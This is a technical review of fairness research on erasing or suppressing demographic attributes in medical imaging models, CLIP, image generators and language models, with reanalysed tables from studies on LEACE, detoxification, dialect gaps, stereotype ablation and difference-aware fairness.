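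The results for race were less clear. On BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 points to 4.4, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. On RAD-DINO, the gap fell only slightly, from 10.6 to 9.6. The gaps between men and women were close to zero before and after erasure.

The result for young patients looks like a success for removal. But Askari and Golnari report only gaps, and a gap also shrinks when the reference group gets worse. The BiomedCLIP gaps fit both of the following accounts equally well (all figures are percentage points, and a plus sign in the last two columns means more missed illness):

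| Age | Gap before | Gap after | Change in the group's own rate if the 60–80 rate stayed the same | Change in the group's own rate if the 60–80 rate rose by 11.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | +16.7 | +5.4 | −11.3 | 0 |
| 40–60 | +8.6 | +3.5 | −5.1 | +6.2 |
| 60–80 (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +11.3 |
| 80 and over | −2.7 | +3.5 | +6.2 | +17.5 |

In the first account, young patients gain and the oldest lose, while in the second, three groups lose and none gain. Askari and Golnari needed each group's rate to compute the gaps, so publishing those rates would show which account is correct.

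Under either account, the model missed illness slightly less often in patients over 80 than in patients aged 60 to 80 before erasure, and slightly more often afterwards. The previous section suggests that this happened because linear erasure lowers the scores of groups in which disease is more common, and abnormal chest X-rays are more common in old people. Erasing age should therefore make the model call more old people healthy and fewer young people. The changes relative to the reference group follow this pattern, rising steadily from −11.3 points for the youngest patients to +6.2 for the oldest. If this mechanism explains the result, erasure shifted some of the missed diagnoses from younger patients to older ones. That might still be worth doing, since the model had been missing far more illness in the young, but it is different from missing less illness overall.

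The evidence is also limited. Askari and Golnari trained the networks with only three random seeds and describe their confidence intervals as crude. They fitted LEACE on all 15,000 patients, including those used for testing, which a hospital could not do with future patients. They meant the erasure as a way to analyze the model, not as a fix to deploy. They also ran it only on CheXpert. On a second collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the ordinary model had a different age pattern: it missed patients aged 60 to 80 less often than those aged 40 to 60.

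LEACE also didn't remove all the demographic information. A small neural network could still tell men from women using the erased RAD-DINO features, with an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.998 before erasure. On BiomedCLIP, the network's AUC for sex fell from 0.914 to 0.794. Its AUC for age fell from 0.820 to 0.561 on BiomedCLIP and from 0.853 to 0.692 on RAD-DINO. The age gap shrank more on BiomedCLIP, which also lost more age information, but a comparison of two models can't show much.

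Developers also erase attributes to protect privacy, but erasure didn't help in Askari and Golnari's experiments. They attacked their own models by trying to guess whether a given patient's scans had been in the training data. After erasure, the attack's AUC went from 0.698 to 0.700 on BiomedCLIP and from 0.907 to 0.913 on RAD-DINO. On CheXpert, how strongly a patient's features revealed their sex, race or age did not predict how vulnerable that patient was to the attack. Without erasure, replacing the small neural network with a linear classifier on the RAD-DINO features cut the attack's AUC from 0.907 to 0.694, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

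### Two ways to hide a patient's sex

Parikh and colleagues also experimented on CheXpert, with sex as the attribute and two conditions to detect: edema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart. They removed half of the women with each condition from the data, so that it became rarer among women. Then they trained models to hide sex in two ways. The first made the features look the same for men and women overall. The second made them look the same only among people with the same diagnosis, the milder approach from the previous section. The results for edema were:

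| | Ordinary model | Sex hidden overall | Sex hidden within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Best probe's AUC for sex | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gap in error rates between the sexes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gap in calibration between the sexes | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The results for enlarged hearts were almost the same. Both methods brought the error rates closer together and lowered AUC by about 0.01, but they also created a calibration gap that the ordinary model hardly had. This gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the average predicted risk is from the true rate. After sex was hidden, the same predicted risk corresponded to different true rates for men and women. Since the researchers had made edema rarer among women, the model presumably overstated women's risk relative to men's. This matters when doctors use the predicted risk itself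 instead of a yes-or-no answer.

Hiding sex overall did surprisingly little damage on X-rays. On five tabular datasets, the same approach lowered AUC by 0.07 to 0.19, and in four of the five it widened the gap in error rates. On Dutch census data, the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many earlier successes came from methods that removed the attribute only partly and so acted as a mild constraint on the model. The X-ray models fit that explanation, because a probe could still predict sex from them better than chance.

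Hiding the attribute within each diagnosis can remove information about how severe a disease is. Suppose ill patients in one group tend to reach the hospital later, with more advanced disease. To make ill patients in both groups look alike, the model must represent a severe case from one group in the same way as a milder case from the other, so a doctor could no longer use the features to judge severity. But these features will continue to hide the group within each diagnosis if a disease becomes more common in one group, as might happen at another hospital, as long as the ill and the healthy people in each group look the same as before. Under the same change, features that hid the group overall will start to reveal it again.

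Newer methods aim to remove less. In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (2026) trained a model to separate disease from demographic information and tested it on 34,809 CheXpert images, in eight groups defined by combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. They report fairer results across these groups and only a slight fall in average AUC. Their main figure, a 59% reduction in demographic structure, describes the model's features, but patients would want to know how often the model misses illness in their group.

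### Shortcut or overlap?

Suppose that erasing age makes a model worse at detecting glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. The model may have been using age as a shortcut, treating eyes that looked old as diseased. Or erasing age may have also erased evidence of the disease, because aging and glaucoma both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The loss of accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

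Ritvij Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, designed a test to tell them apart. A shortcut works only if age predicts the disease, so it should stop working among patients for whom age predicts nothing. An overlap is in the image itself and should remain. The test has four steps:

1. Pair each ill patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age is within two years, and discard everyone else. In the remaining patients, age and sex say almost nothing about who is ill.
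2. Train a simple classifier on these pairs, erase age and sex from the features, train it again, and record the change in AUC.
3. Shuffle the ages and sexes randomly among the patients, erase the meaningless "age" and "sex" that result, and record the change. Average this over 20 shuffles.
4. Subtract the second change from the first.

The third step matters because deleting any two directions from the features can reduce accuracy. Subtracting that loss leaves the extra loss from erasing the real age and sex. A single random pairing may also give an unusual result by chance, so Sharma repeated the procedure with 20 different pairings.

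Sharma applied the test to six pretrained models, three for photographs of the retina and three for chest X-rays. Without matching, erasing age and sex lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and disease. The largest losses were on PAPILA, a small set of retinal photographs, where the AUC for glaucoma fell by 0.057, 0.090 and 0.032 for the three models. The losses on chest X-rays ranged from 0.013 to 0.026.

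After matching 79 pairs of PAPILA patients by age, the loss was no longer detectable in any of the three models. The classifiers could still recognize glaucoma in the matched pairs, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80, although age and sex alone predicted no better than chance. For glaucoma in a larger set of photographs, and for enlarged hearts on X-rays, some models still showed an excess loss of up to 0.008 after matching by age. This excess disappeared when Sharma also matched by sex, so an auditor who had matched only by age would have mistaken a sex shortcut for biology. PAPILA had too few pairs to match by both.

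Sharma concludes that a shortcut best explains each of the 12 losses. This conclusion depends on how well the test detects a real overlap, which Sharma checked by planting one. In the larger retinal set, erasing age and sex originally lowered one model's AUC by 0.022. When Sharma shifted the features of the diseased eyes a quarter of a standard deviation toward "older", the loss on all patients rose to 0.081, but the excess after matching was only 0.004, below the 0.005 that Sharma considers the smallest excess the test can resolve. Doubling the shift raised the loss on all patients to 0.125 and the excess to 0.007. In the matched pairs, the classifier had rebuilt most of the erased signal from other, related features.

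So an overlap can account for several points of lost AUC and still almost vanish after matching, which makes the PAPILA result weaker evidence for a shortcut than it first appears. The evidence is firmer for enlarged hearts, where the same two shifts produced excesses of 0.010 and 0.024, while the real data gave almost exactly zero.

The word "shortcut" also covers two situations here. The healthy people in PAPILA are younger than the patients because of how the dataset was assembled, and a model that learned this age gap would be learning an artifact of the collection. But glaucoma also becomes more common with age in the general population, and a model that learned this would be using a real difference in risk. Matching removes the link between age and disease in both cases, so the test cannot distinguish the two. In a clinic where the link is real, erasing age could still make the model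 miss more glaucoma in older patients, by the same mechanism as in the cutoff example.

Leaving the shortcut in place also harms people. Among healthy eyes in PAPILA, Sharma compared the ten with the highest glaucoma scores and the ten with the lowest. The high scorers were 15 years older on average but had similar cup-to-disc ratios, a measurement doctors use to look for glaucoma. Healthy older people were therefore more likely to get a false alarm. Further training on PAPILA made this worse, raising the correlation between age and glaucoma score in healthy eyes from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. The overall AUC hardly changed, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

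Sharma measured the drop in AUC after erasure but did not report missed diagnoses or false alarms by age group, so the experiment shows why AUC fell but not whose diagnoses changed. A linear edit also may not be enough to remove the shortcut. In the larger retinal set, a small neural network predicted whether a patient was 60 or older with an AUC of 0.721 after LEACE, compared with 0.722 before.

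### Making a model forget "young woman"

Some developers want a model to stop recognizing a whole category of people. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, discussed earlier, tests which categories the model predicts instead. The researchers used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They gave it 19,962 photographs of celebrities and four captions, one for each combination of age and sex, such as "a photo of a young woman". CLIP assigns each face the caption that matches best.

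They tried three ways of making it forget young women. The first deletes the "young woman" caption. The second also deletes it, but blends its numerical representation into those of the other three captions, mostly into the most similar ones. The third leaves the caption in place and removes from every image the direction that separates the average young woman from the average of everyone else. They report how much each group's accuracy changed and how far apart the best and worst groups were, from which each group's own accuracy follows (shown here for one of the three versions of CLIP they tested):

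| Group | Photographs | Before | Caption deleted | Caption blended into the others | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 10,331 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Old women | 1,916 | 26% | 97% | 96% | 26% |
| Young men | 4,783 | 92% | 93% | 78% | 63% |
| Old men | 2,932 | 45% | 45% | 74% | 11% |

Deleting the caption "young woman" raised CLIP's accuracy on old women from 26% to 97% without making it better at recognizing them. CLIP had previously called most of them young women, and with that caption gone, "old woman" was the closest one left. The same thing happened to the young women. If all 10,331 of them received the caption "old woman", only about 15% of the faces with that caption would belong to old women. Measuring accuracy separately for each true group is usually good advice, but it misses this problem because it does not measure how often a label is wrong.

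In all three versions of the model, predictions moved from young women to old women, and hardly at all to young men. The researchers attribute this to how CLIP represents faces. Average images of young and old women are more alike (similarity 0.945, where 1 is identical) than those of young women and young men (0.885). Comparing these similarities before removing a category is useful because it suggests which group the model will confuse with the missing one.

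Removing the direction produced a clear example of leveling down. Accuracy fell sharply for three of the four groups and stayed at 26% for the fourth. This narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from 73 percentage points to 53, which a developer might report as greater fairness.

The experiment tested CLIP only on classifying people's age and sex, not on tasks with more direct consequences, such as diagnosis, lending or transcription. A wrong caption harms a young woman only if another system uses it, for example to search a photo library. The first two methods also guarantee that every young woman gets the wrong caption, because the correct one no longer exists. The researchers tested one collection of photographs and made the model forget only one group, which was the largest. Forgetting a small group could have quite different effects.

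The researchers wrongly explain the third method's partial failure by arguing that no linear method could have made the model forget. They cite *LEACE* for the claim that perfect linear erasure requires the two groups' average features to point at right angles, whereas the average image of a young woman and the average image of everyone else point in nearly the same direction in CLIP's feature space (a similarity of 0.929). The theorem in *LEACE* requires only that the two groups have equal average features after the edit, which a linear edit can always achieve, whatever the angle between the averages was. Removing the difference between the averages, as the third method does, is enough by itself, although the researchers then rescaled every image, which can disturb the result slightly.

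The model still gave 64% of young women the right caption, but a high score on that one group is compatible with complete erasure. Erasure stops a linear classifier from doing better than a constant guess, and a constant guess of "young woman" is right for every young woman. Measuring forgetting would have required training a new classifier and testing whether it could separate young women from everyone else.

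The researchers were also surprised that removing the direction more strongly brought back some of the original behavior, but this follows from arithmetic. Subtracting an image's component along a direction once removes it, while subtracting it twice reverses its sign, which restores the original distance between every pair of images. This does not affect the main finding about where the predictions went, which the researchers measured directly.

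### Side effects in image generators

In research on image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which draw pictures from a written description, "concept erasure" instead means editing the generator so that it stops drawing a chosen thing, such as a celebrity, an artist's style or nudity. Some methods redirect the words for the unwanted thing to something unrelated, and others retrain part of the generator. Either way, engineers try not to change anything else it draws.

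Attempts to erase one concept from an image generator without affecting others often fail. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts that combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colors and materials, such as "a small red metallic chair". Before erasure, the generator drew the requested object about 92% of the time. Afterward, it drew the objects it was supposed to keep only 53% to 68% of the time, depending on the method. Concepts closer in meaning to the erased one were damaged more, so erasing "red car" also damaged "red bus". The erased concept also often came back under another name. After an edit to remove "vehicle", for instance, the generator would still draw a car.

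By analogy, erasing one group of people might damage the generator's pictures of similar groups. The experiment didn't test this, because it used only objects and left out the "person" category.

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested erasure on real people. They chose 50 celebrities, balanced by gender and ethnicity, and erased each one with five methods. They then used face-recognition software to check whether the generator could still draw 15 randomly chosen celebrities and the five that ChatGPT named as most similar to the erased one. With one method, the share of recognizable pictures barely changed for the random celebrities (78.7% to 78.1%) but fell from 82.2% to 68.6% for the similar ones. A second method damaged both sets, with a drop from 84.4% to 67.5% for the similar celebrities. The other three caused little or no loss, and two of them improved the pictures of similar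 celebrities.

Erasing one person from a model can also harm its results for similar people, but a developer can avoid most of this damage by choosing a different method. Some of the same methods also caused larger losses for objects than for people. One reduced accuracy for similar objects from 94.5% to 79.4% but did not reduce it for similar celebrities. The figures for both objects and celebrities are much better than those of Saha and colleagues, probably in part because Wei and colleagues used simpler prompts that didn't specify sizes or colors.

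They also tested whether an edit changes who appears when the prompt asks only for "a person". They measured whether the generator's pictures of "a person" were more similar to its pictures of "a man" or "a woman", with a positive score meaning more similar to "a man". They compared White people with Black and Asian people in the same way. The unedited generator leaned slightly toward men (0.005) and more toward White people (0.031 compared with Black people and 0.021 compared with Asian people).

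The method that had damaged similar faces while sparing random ones raised the score for bias toward men to 0.012 after erasing celebrities. It also raised this score after erasing objects, art styles, brands or offensive content. Wei and colleagues write that the method increased ethnic bias too, but in their results table its scores for White over Black people fell in every case, and its scores for White over Asian people fell or stayed the same. Other methods raised some scores and lowered others.

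These shifts are a few thousandths on an image-similarity scale and come from only 15 sets of prompts for gender and 10 for ethnicity, so they are weak evidence that erasing one thing makes another group disappear. If a generator drew fewer Black people after an edit, the score might reflect that indirectly, but confirming it would require counting the faces, as auditors of generators trained on filtered images do.

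Neither team erased a demographic group, so these experiments don't test how removing, say, an ethnicity from a generator affects its pictures of other ethnicities. Wei and colleagues report one average for all 50 celebrities, so a reader cannot tell whether erasing one Black actress makes the generator worse at drawing other Black actresses, or whether erasure affects Black and White celebrities equally. Since they balanced the 50 by gender and ethnicity, they could answer both questions by breaking down their existing results.

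## Experiments that suppress dialect and identity in language models

OpenAI's language model GPT-2, released in 2019, learned from web pages that contained slurs and threats, and it sometimes reproduced them. Researchers responded with detoxification, which changes a model or its output so that it produces less abuse. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that the methods of the time unintentionally made GPT-2 worse at handling dialect and identity words.

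### Detoxification in 2021

Their main measure was perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it)],

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Detoxification should raise perplexity on abusive text and leave it unchanged on harmless text.

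Xu and colleagues applied four methods to a medium-sized version of GPT-2:

- Domain-adaptive pretraining continues the model's training on harmless comments only, so that it forgets abusive language.
- Plug and play language models (PPLM) use a classifier that recognizes toxicity from GPT-2's internal features. As the model writes, the method pushes those features away from whatever the classifier considers toxic.
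- GeDi combines GPT-2's probabilities for the next token with those of a smaller model trained on harmless text. A setting controls the strength of the effect.
- Filtering lets the model write ten continuations and keeps the one that a toxicity classifier rates least toxic.

All four methods relied on the same collection of online comments, which human annotators had labeled for toxicity. Xu and colleagues tested them on tweets in African American English, the same tweets rewritten in mainstream American English, and 1,000 tweets that named minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They used an automatic toxicity scorer to separate abusive tweets from harmless ones.

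PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless mainstream tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that named minority identities. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on harmless tweets in African American English. Part of the increase arose because the methods were trained on comments but tested on tweets. This mismatch affects all the tweets, though perhaps not equally.

Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on the mainstream versions of the same tweets. The ratio climbed to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives each token, so at that ratio GPT-2 gave a token of African American English, on average, about one four-hundredth of the probability it gave a mainstream one. This doesn't mean that its writing was 400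 times worse, because a few tokens with a probability near zero can raise perplexity enormously. At GeDi's default setting perplexity was nearly infinite, so the main comparison used a setting 100 times weaker.

Perplexity also doesn't measure the side effects of filtering, because filtering doesn't change the model's probabilities. Xu and colleagues therefore had each model continue the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and asked crowdworkers to compare the results with continuations by the ordinary GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower after prompts in African American English, and the models' ability to stay on topic declined most. On that measure, workers preferred GeDi's text only half as often after African American English prompts as after mainstream ones. For example, given the start of a tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting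 a woman, a detoxified model continued with someone in their sixties wearing a dress.

### How the labels confused dialect with abuse

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labeled comments. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much abuse also targets minorities, so words for these groups often appear in comments that really are toxic. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the identity words themselves as signs of toxicity. Each detoxification method then acts on these spurious correlations. Further training on comments labeled harmless makes the model forget the dialect along with the abuse, while the methods that use a classifier or a second model steer the text away from both.

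Systems that count words from a list of offensive terms can also rate African American English as more offensive than mainstream English when the message is the same. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, collected 346 texts in African American English from tweets, song lyrics, interviews and other sources, and had people who speak the dialect rewrite them in mainstream English with the same meaning and tone. The originals contained an average of 0.33 words from a list of offensive terms, and the rewritten versions contained 0.25.

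If the labels cause the damage, better labels should reduce it while still allowing detoxification. Xu and colleagues suggest this, but note that careful annotation costs more and that methods for training on biased labels were still far from perfect. They expected the same problem wherever developers use biased labels to steer a model, for example toward more positive text.

The crowdworkers who judged the continuations may have known African American English no better than the annotators who labeled the comments. If so, their ratings of style and fluency in the dialect are less reliable than their ratings of whether a text stayed on topic.

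### Dialect gaps in newer models

Companies now control what their models write mainly through alignment, which is further training that rewards answers people rate as helpful and harmless. The reward often comes from a reward model trained to predict those ratings, so bias against a dialect could enter through that model as it did through the toxicity labels. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models are biased against African American English.

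Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less consistent pattern. Yang gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems and correct answers, with the problems written in either mainstream or African American English. Eight of the ten favored one dialect overall, but the favored dialect changed with the subject. On average, the models scored the mainstream versions higher for algorithm problems and the African American English versions higher for logic and planning. The differences were small, and in one family of models the preference reversed after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. A language model trained on these rewards would get mixed signals about dialect rather than a steady push against it.

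Safety training may even reduce differences in how models respond to dialects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the standard Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with an "uncensored" version that lacks its safeguards. On prompts in African American English, accuracy was only about 1% lower without the safeguards, but the answers were simpler, with reading-ease scores 11% higher. The paper suggests that safeguards limit how much a model changes its style in response to dialect. The comparison would be stronger evidence that removing safeguards widens the gap between dialects if reading-ease scores for answers to mainstream English prompts rose by less than 11%.

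The performance gap has persisted across several generations of models. Deas and colleagues found that models up to GPT-4 had more difficulty interpreting and producing African American English than mainstream English. Yang found lower accuracy on African American English in every model family tested, including GPT-5.5, on problems in math, algorithms, logic and planning. In nine open models, prediction loss was also higher on the African American English versions, by an average of 0.56, which corresponds to a perplexity about 1.75 times as high. These studies tested finished models, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from safety training and how much from the scarcity of the dialect in the training text. Deas and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.07% of the documents in one widely used web collection reflect African American English.

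### Similar features, lower accuracy

*The Dialect Tax* suggests that the similarity of a model's internal features across dialects may be an unreliable check on whether aligning those features has closed the accuracy gap. Yang compared African American English versions of mainstream texts with versions altered by noise, such as dropping 15% of the characters or capitalizing letters at random, and with translations into languages such as French and Yoruba. For each change, Yang measured how similar the model's final-layer features were to those for the original text and how much accuracy fell. The African American English versions had the most similar features but the largest loss of accuracy, 3.09 percentage points, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points for noise and translation.

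The usual similarity measure, the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, can hide a small but consistent difference. Suppose the African American English features differ from those for the other dialect only by an extra component, one-tenth as long as the rest and always in the same direction. The cosine is then about 0.995, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. A linear classifier using that direction could still tell the dialects apart perfectly if nothing else varies along it. Yang's probes came close to this, identifying the dialect from the models' features at the answer step with at least 99% accuracy in all nine open models.

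Similar features therefore don't guarantee similar answers. A developer who tried to remove dialect from a model and checked only the average similarity could conclude that the removal had worked even though the dialect information and the accuracy gap both remained.

Yang also tested whether the gap comes from how models split text into tokens. Standard tokenizers tend to break African American English into more pieces than mainstream English, so Yang forced the models to read the problems one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant overall change. Most of the problem seems to lie in what the models learned. But Yang did not train or edit any models, so it is still unclear whether erasing dialect from their features would close the gap or would also erase information they need to understand the dialect.

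### Switching off the features behind a stereotype

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried to remove racial and gender stereotypes from a model while keeping its ability to recognize demographic groups. Linking the name Ayanna to Black women reflects who has that name and could be useful in translation or search, whereas linking "janitor" to a particular race is a stereotype. If the model uses the same internal features for both, removing the stereotype will also remove the recognition.

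They worked with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, of which only a few are active at any moment. A researcher can set one of these features to zero, a step called ablation, and observe how the output changes. The experiment had four steps:

1. Give the model eight words at a time and have it write a label after each. The words are either names or professions, and the labels are four races, two genders or, for professions only, five levels of education.
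2. Score each feature in two ways. Attribution estimates how much the model's probability for its answer would fall if the feature were zero. Correlation measures how closely the feature's activity follows a particular group.
3. Set the 100 highest-scoring features in each layer to zero.
4. Repeat the tasks. Accuracy on 400 names, 50 for each combination of race and gender, serves as the control. The stereotype score measures how far the labels for 41 professions depart from equal shares for every group.

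The stereotype score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P × log(P/R), where P is the share of a profession's labels that went to a group and R is the share in the reference. It is zero when the two match. The results for race and gender were:

| Features set to zero | Chosen by | Names labeled correctly, before → after | Change in profession stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | Attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | −34.2% |
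| Race of names | Correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | +23.6% |
| Race of names | Both lists | 94.9% → 95.1% | +96.0% |
| Race of professions | Attribution | 94.9% → 94.3% | −23.1% |
| Race of professions | Correlation | 94.9% → 81.1% | +11.1% |
| Gender of names | Attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | −6.1% |
| Gender of professions | Attribution | 87.3% → 87.3% | −3.5% |

The best edit cut the race stereotype score by 34.2% but lowered accuracy on names by two percentage points. It also raised perplexity by 3.4%. This perplexity was computed by running GPT-2 Large on the edited model's output, so it reflects how clean and well formed that output was. Removing features only because they correlate with a group, which is close to what concept erasure does, worsened race stereotypes and in one case also impaired recognition.

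Ablation by attribution reduced fluency more, raising perplexity by 30% on average and by 70.5% for the gender of professions, where stereotypes fell by 3.5%. Shan and Mueller examined some of the features with the highest attribution and found that they respond to dates, numbers, program code and technical language rather than to words about race or gender. They interpret these as signs of formality that the model associates with competence and so with particular groups. Features this general probably also serve other functions in the model, which would explain the loss of fluency.

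An average over 41 professions can also hide increases in stereotyping for some of them. After the race edit, stereotypes fell sharply for engineers, developers and sheriffs, but rose for janitors, carpenters, sewers and counselors. Someone who cares about stereotypes of manual workers might therefore reject the edit that looks best overall. Likewise, the two-point fall in name accuracy is an average over four racial groups, and could come mostly from one of them.

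The results also depended on the format of the question. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every race ablation reduced accuracy on names and increased racial stereotypes. If ablating the same features can weaken an association in one word order and strengthen it in the other, a developer can't assume that the improvement will carry over to ordinary conversation.

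The evidence is better for gender. Shan and Mueller also tested the edits on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun's gender is the less common one in the occupation, so a model that relies on stereotypes will get them wrong. Ablating the gender–profession features chosen by attribution raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy rose from 68.3% to 75.8% for male pronouns and from 70.8% to 83.3% for female pronouns. Overall accuracy on Winogender rose from 78.5% to 81.4%. The other three ways of choosing features gave nearly the same improvement, so the result doesn't favor attribution.

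The education score measures how far the model's answers are from the distribution of education levels in US labor statistics, rather than from equal shares, and ablation by attribution raised it by 75.5%. The edited model answered "Bachelor" for almost everything. Before the edit, it said that counselors need a master's degree 75% of the time and a bachelor's degree 25% of the time. Afterwards, it answered bachelor's degree 86% of the time and high school 14% of the time. The same edit reduced gender and race stereotypes by about a tenth each. Ablation by correlation cut the education score by 30.7% but slightly increased race stereotypes. The education results show that an edit can reduce a stereotype while destroying ordinary knowledge, though they don't show harm to a demographic group.

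### Unlearning a stereotype

Another approach is to retrain the model. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, had three small open models unlearn the association between gender and money. This kind of unlearning targets an association rather than particular people's records. The training data consist of questions such as "Who are wealthy?", each with a stereotyped answer ("men") and an opposite one ("women"). The training goal combines four parts:

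total loss = λ₁ × log P(stereotyped answer) − λ₂ × log P(opposite answer) + λ₃ × [P(stereotyped answer) − P(opposite answer)]² + λ₄ × (distance from the original model on unrelated questions).

Minimizing the total makes "men" less probable and "women" more probable. The squared term keeps the stereotype from reversing, and the last term preserves the model's general abilities. The λ values set the weight of each term.

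Arzaghi and colleagues then used the retrained models to predict income, employment and creditworthiness from descriptions of people. They report that unlearning cut the models' gender bias by up to 94.9% and improved demographic parity in these predictions by up to 82%, without loss of accuracy. This is one of the more encouraging results for removal because the benefit carried over to a task that resembles a real decision. However, the descriptions still included each person's sex, so the experiment tested the removal of a stereotype, not of the attribute itself.

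Better demographic parity doesn't establish that women received more accurate predictions, because the income task uses the same census data as Zhao and Gordon's experiment, in which high incomes were more common among men. Determining which sex received more accurate predictions would require error rates for each.

Removing one stereotype can also strengthen others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models and measured bias about gender, profession, religion and race after each. Methods aimed at one type of bias often changed the others, and in most runs the model's general language ability got significantly worse. This decline was smaller in larger models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) measures bias across nine sensitive attributes in three models before and after training them to remove gender bias. A developer who tests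 only the targeted attribute can't detect harm to the others.

### Alignment and awareness of race

Alignment can suppress a model's use of race without anyone deleting it. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment on 9,232 short prompts. Explicit prompts ask whether the model agrees that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". Implicit prompts ask it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model should agree with none of the explicit statements and pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

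Alignment cut agreement with the explicit statements from 49.6% to 8.1%, but the share of implicit prompts in which the model paired "black" with negativity, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Sun and colleagues argue that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colors, so it doesn't apply the caution it learned about race. When they replaced the words with names that suggest a race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time. When they made it clear that the words meant colors, it made the pairing 93.6% of the time, almost the same rate as for the ambiguous prompts.

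They tested this explanation on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its internal activity for "black" and "white" from the ambiguous prompts into a question about whether a word refers to race or color, and measured which answer became more likely. In the aligned model, activity from the ambiguous prompts favored "color" about as strongly as activity from prompts about colors. In the unaligned model, activity from the ambiguous prompts favored neither answer by much.

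They then made the aligned 8B model more aware of race in two ways. Replacing its activity for "black" and "white" with activity from a phrase plainly about race lowered biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples, in which ambiguous uses of the two words received answers about racial groups, lowered them to 42.4%. When they trained only the model's early layers, agreement with explicit stereotypes also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%, but the share of questions the model failed to answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7%. Training all the layers raised that share to 16.8%.

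These interventions are good evidence that how the model interprets the two words affects its answers. It is less clear how much the original pairings have to do with race. If the model treats "black" as a color, it may pair the word with "guilty" because of the color's associations in English, as in "black mark", rather than beliefs about Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, which is reasonable for text that a Black reader might see. But the names test more directly how the model treats people, and with names the aligned model leaned slightly in the opposite direction.

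The experiments also used two models. The 70B model almost never agreed with explicit stereotypes, while the 8B model, whose internals were studied and edited, agreed with 61.1% of them before the intervention. The 431 training answers contained statements about racial disparities at work, so they may have taught the model to be careful about race in general, as well as to recognize when a word refers to race.

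### When groups should be treated differently

Ignoring group membership leads to wrong answers on some questions. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a store that bans headwear. US law may require it to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap. They reviewed 37 existing fairness tests for language models and found that a model could pass 32 of them by treating every group identically.

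Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Half the questions in each set call for distinguishing between groups, and half call for treating them the same. Four sets are about facts, such as US law or who works in which occupation. The other four depend on values, such as whether a stereotyped insult is worse when it targets a marginalized group, or whether an occupation should recruit more members of an underrepresented group. People can reasonably reject some of those values, so a drop in scores on the factual sets is a clearer sign of harm.

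They score a model in two ways. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those right picks divided by the same number plus all the times the model picks a group when it should treat both alike. An invented example shows why both are necessary. A set has 1,000 questions of each kind, and the developer adds an instruction to avoid bias:

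| | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction needed: right group / wrong group / "both the same" | 600 / 100 / 300 | 300 / 50 / 650 |
| Same treatment needed: picks a group / "both the same" | 200 / 800 | 50 / 950 |
| Difference awareness | 60% | 30% |
| Contextual awareness | 75% | 86% |

A conventional fairness test, which covers only questions where groups should be treated the same, would show accuracy rising from 80% to 95%. It would miss the 300 other questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong.

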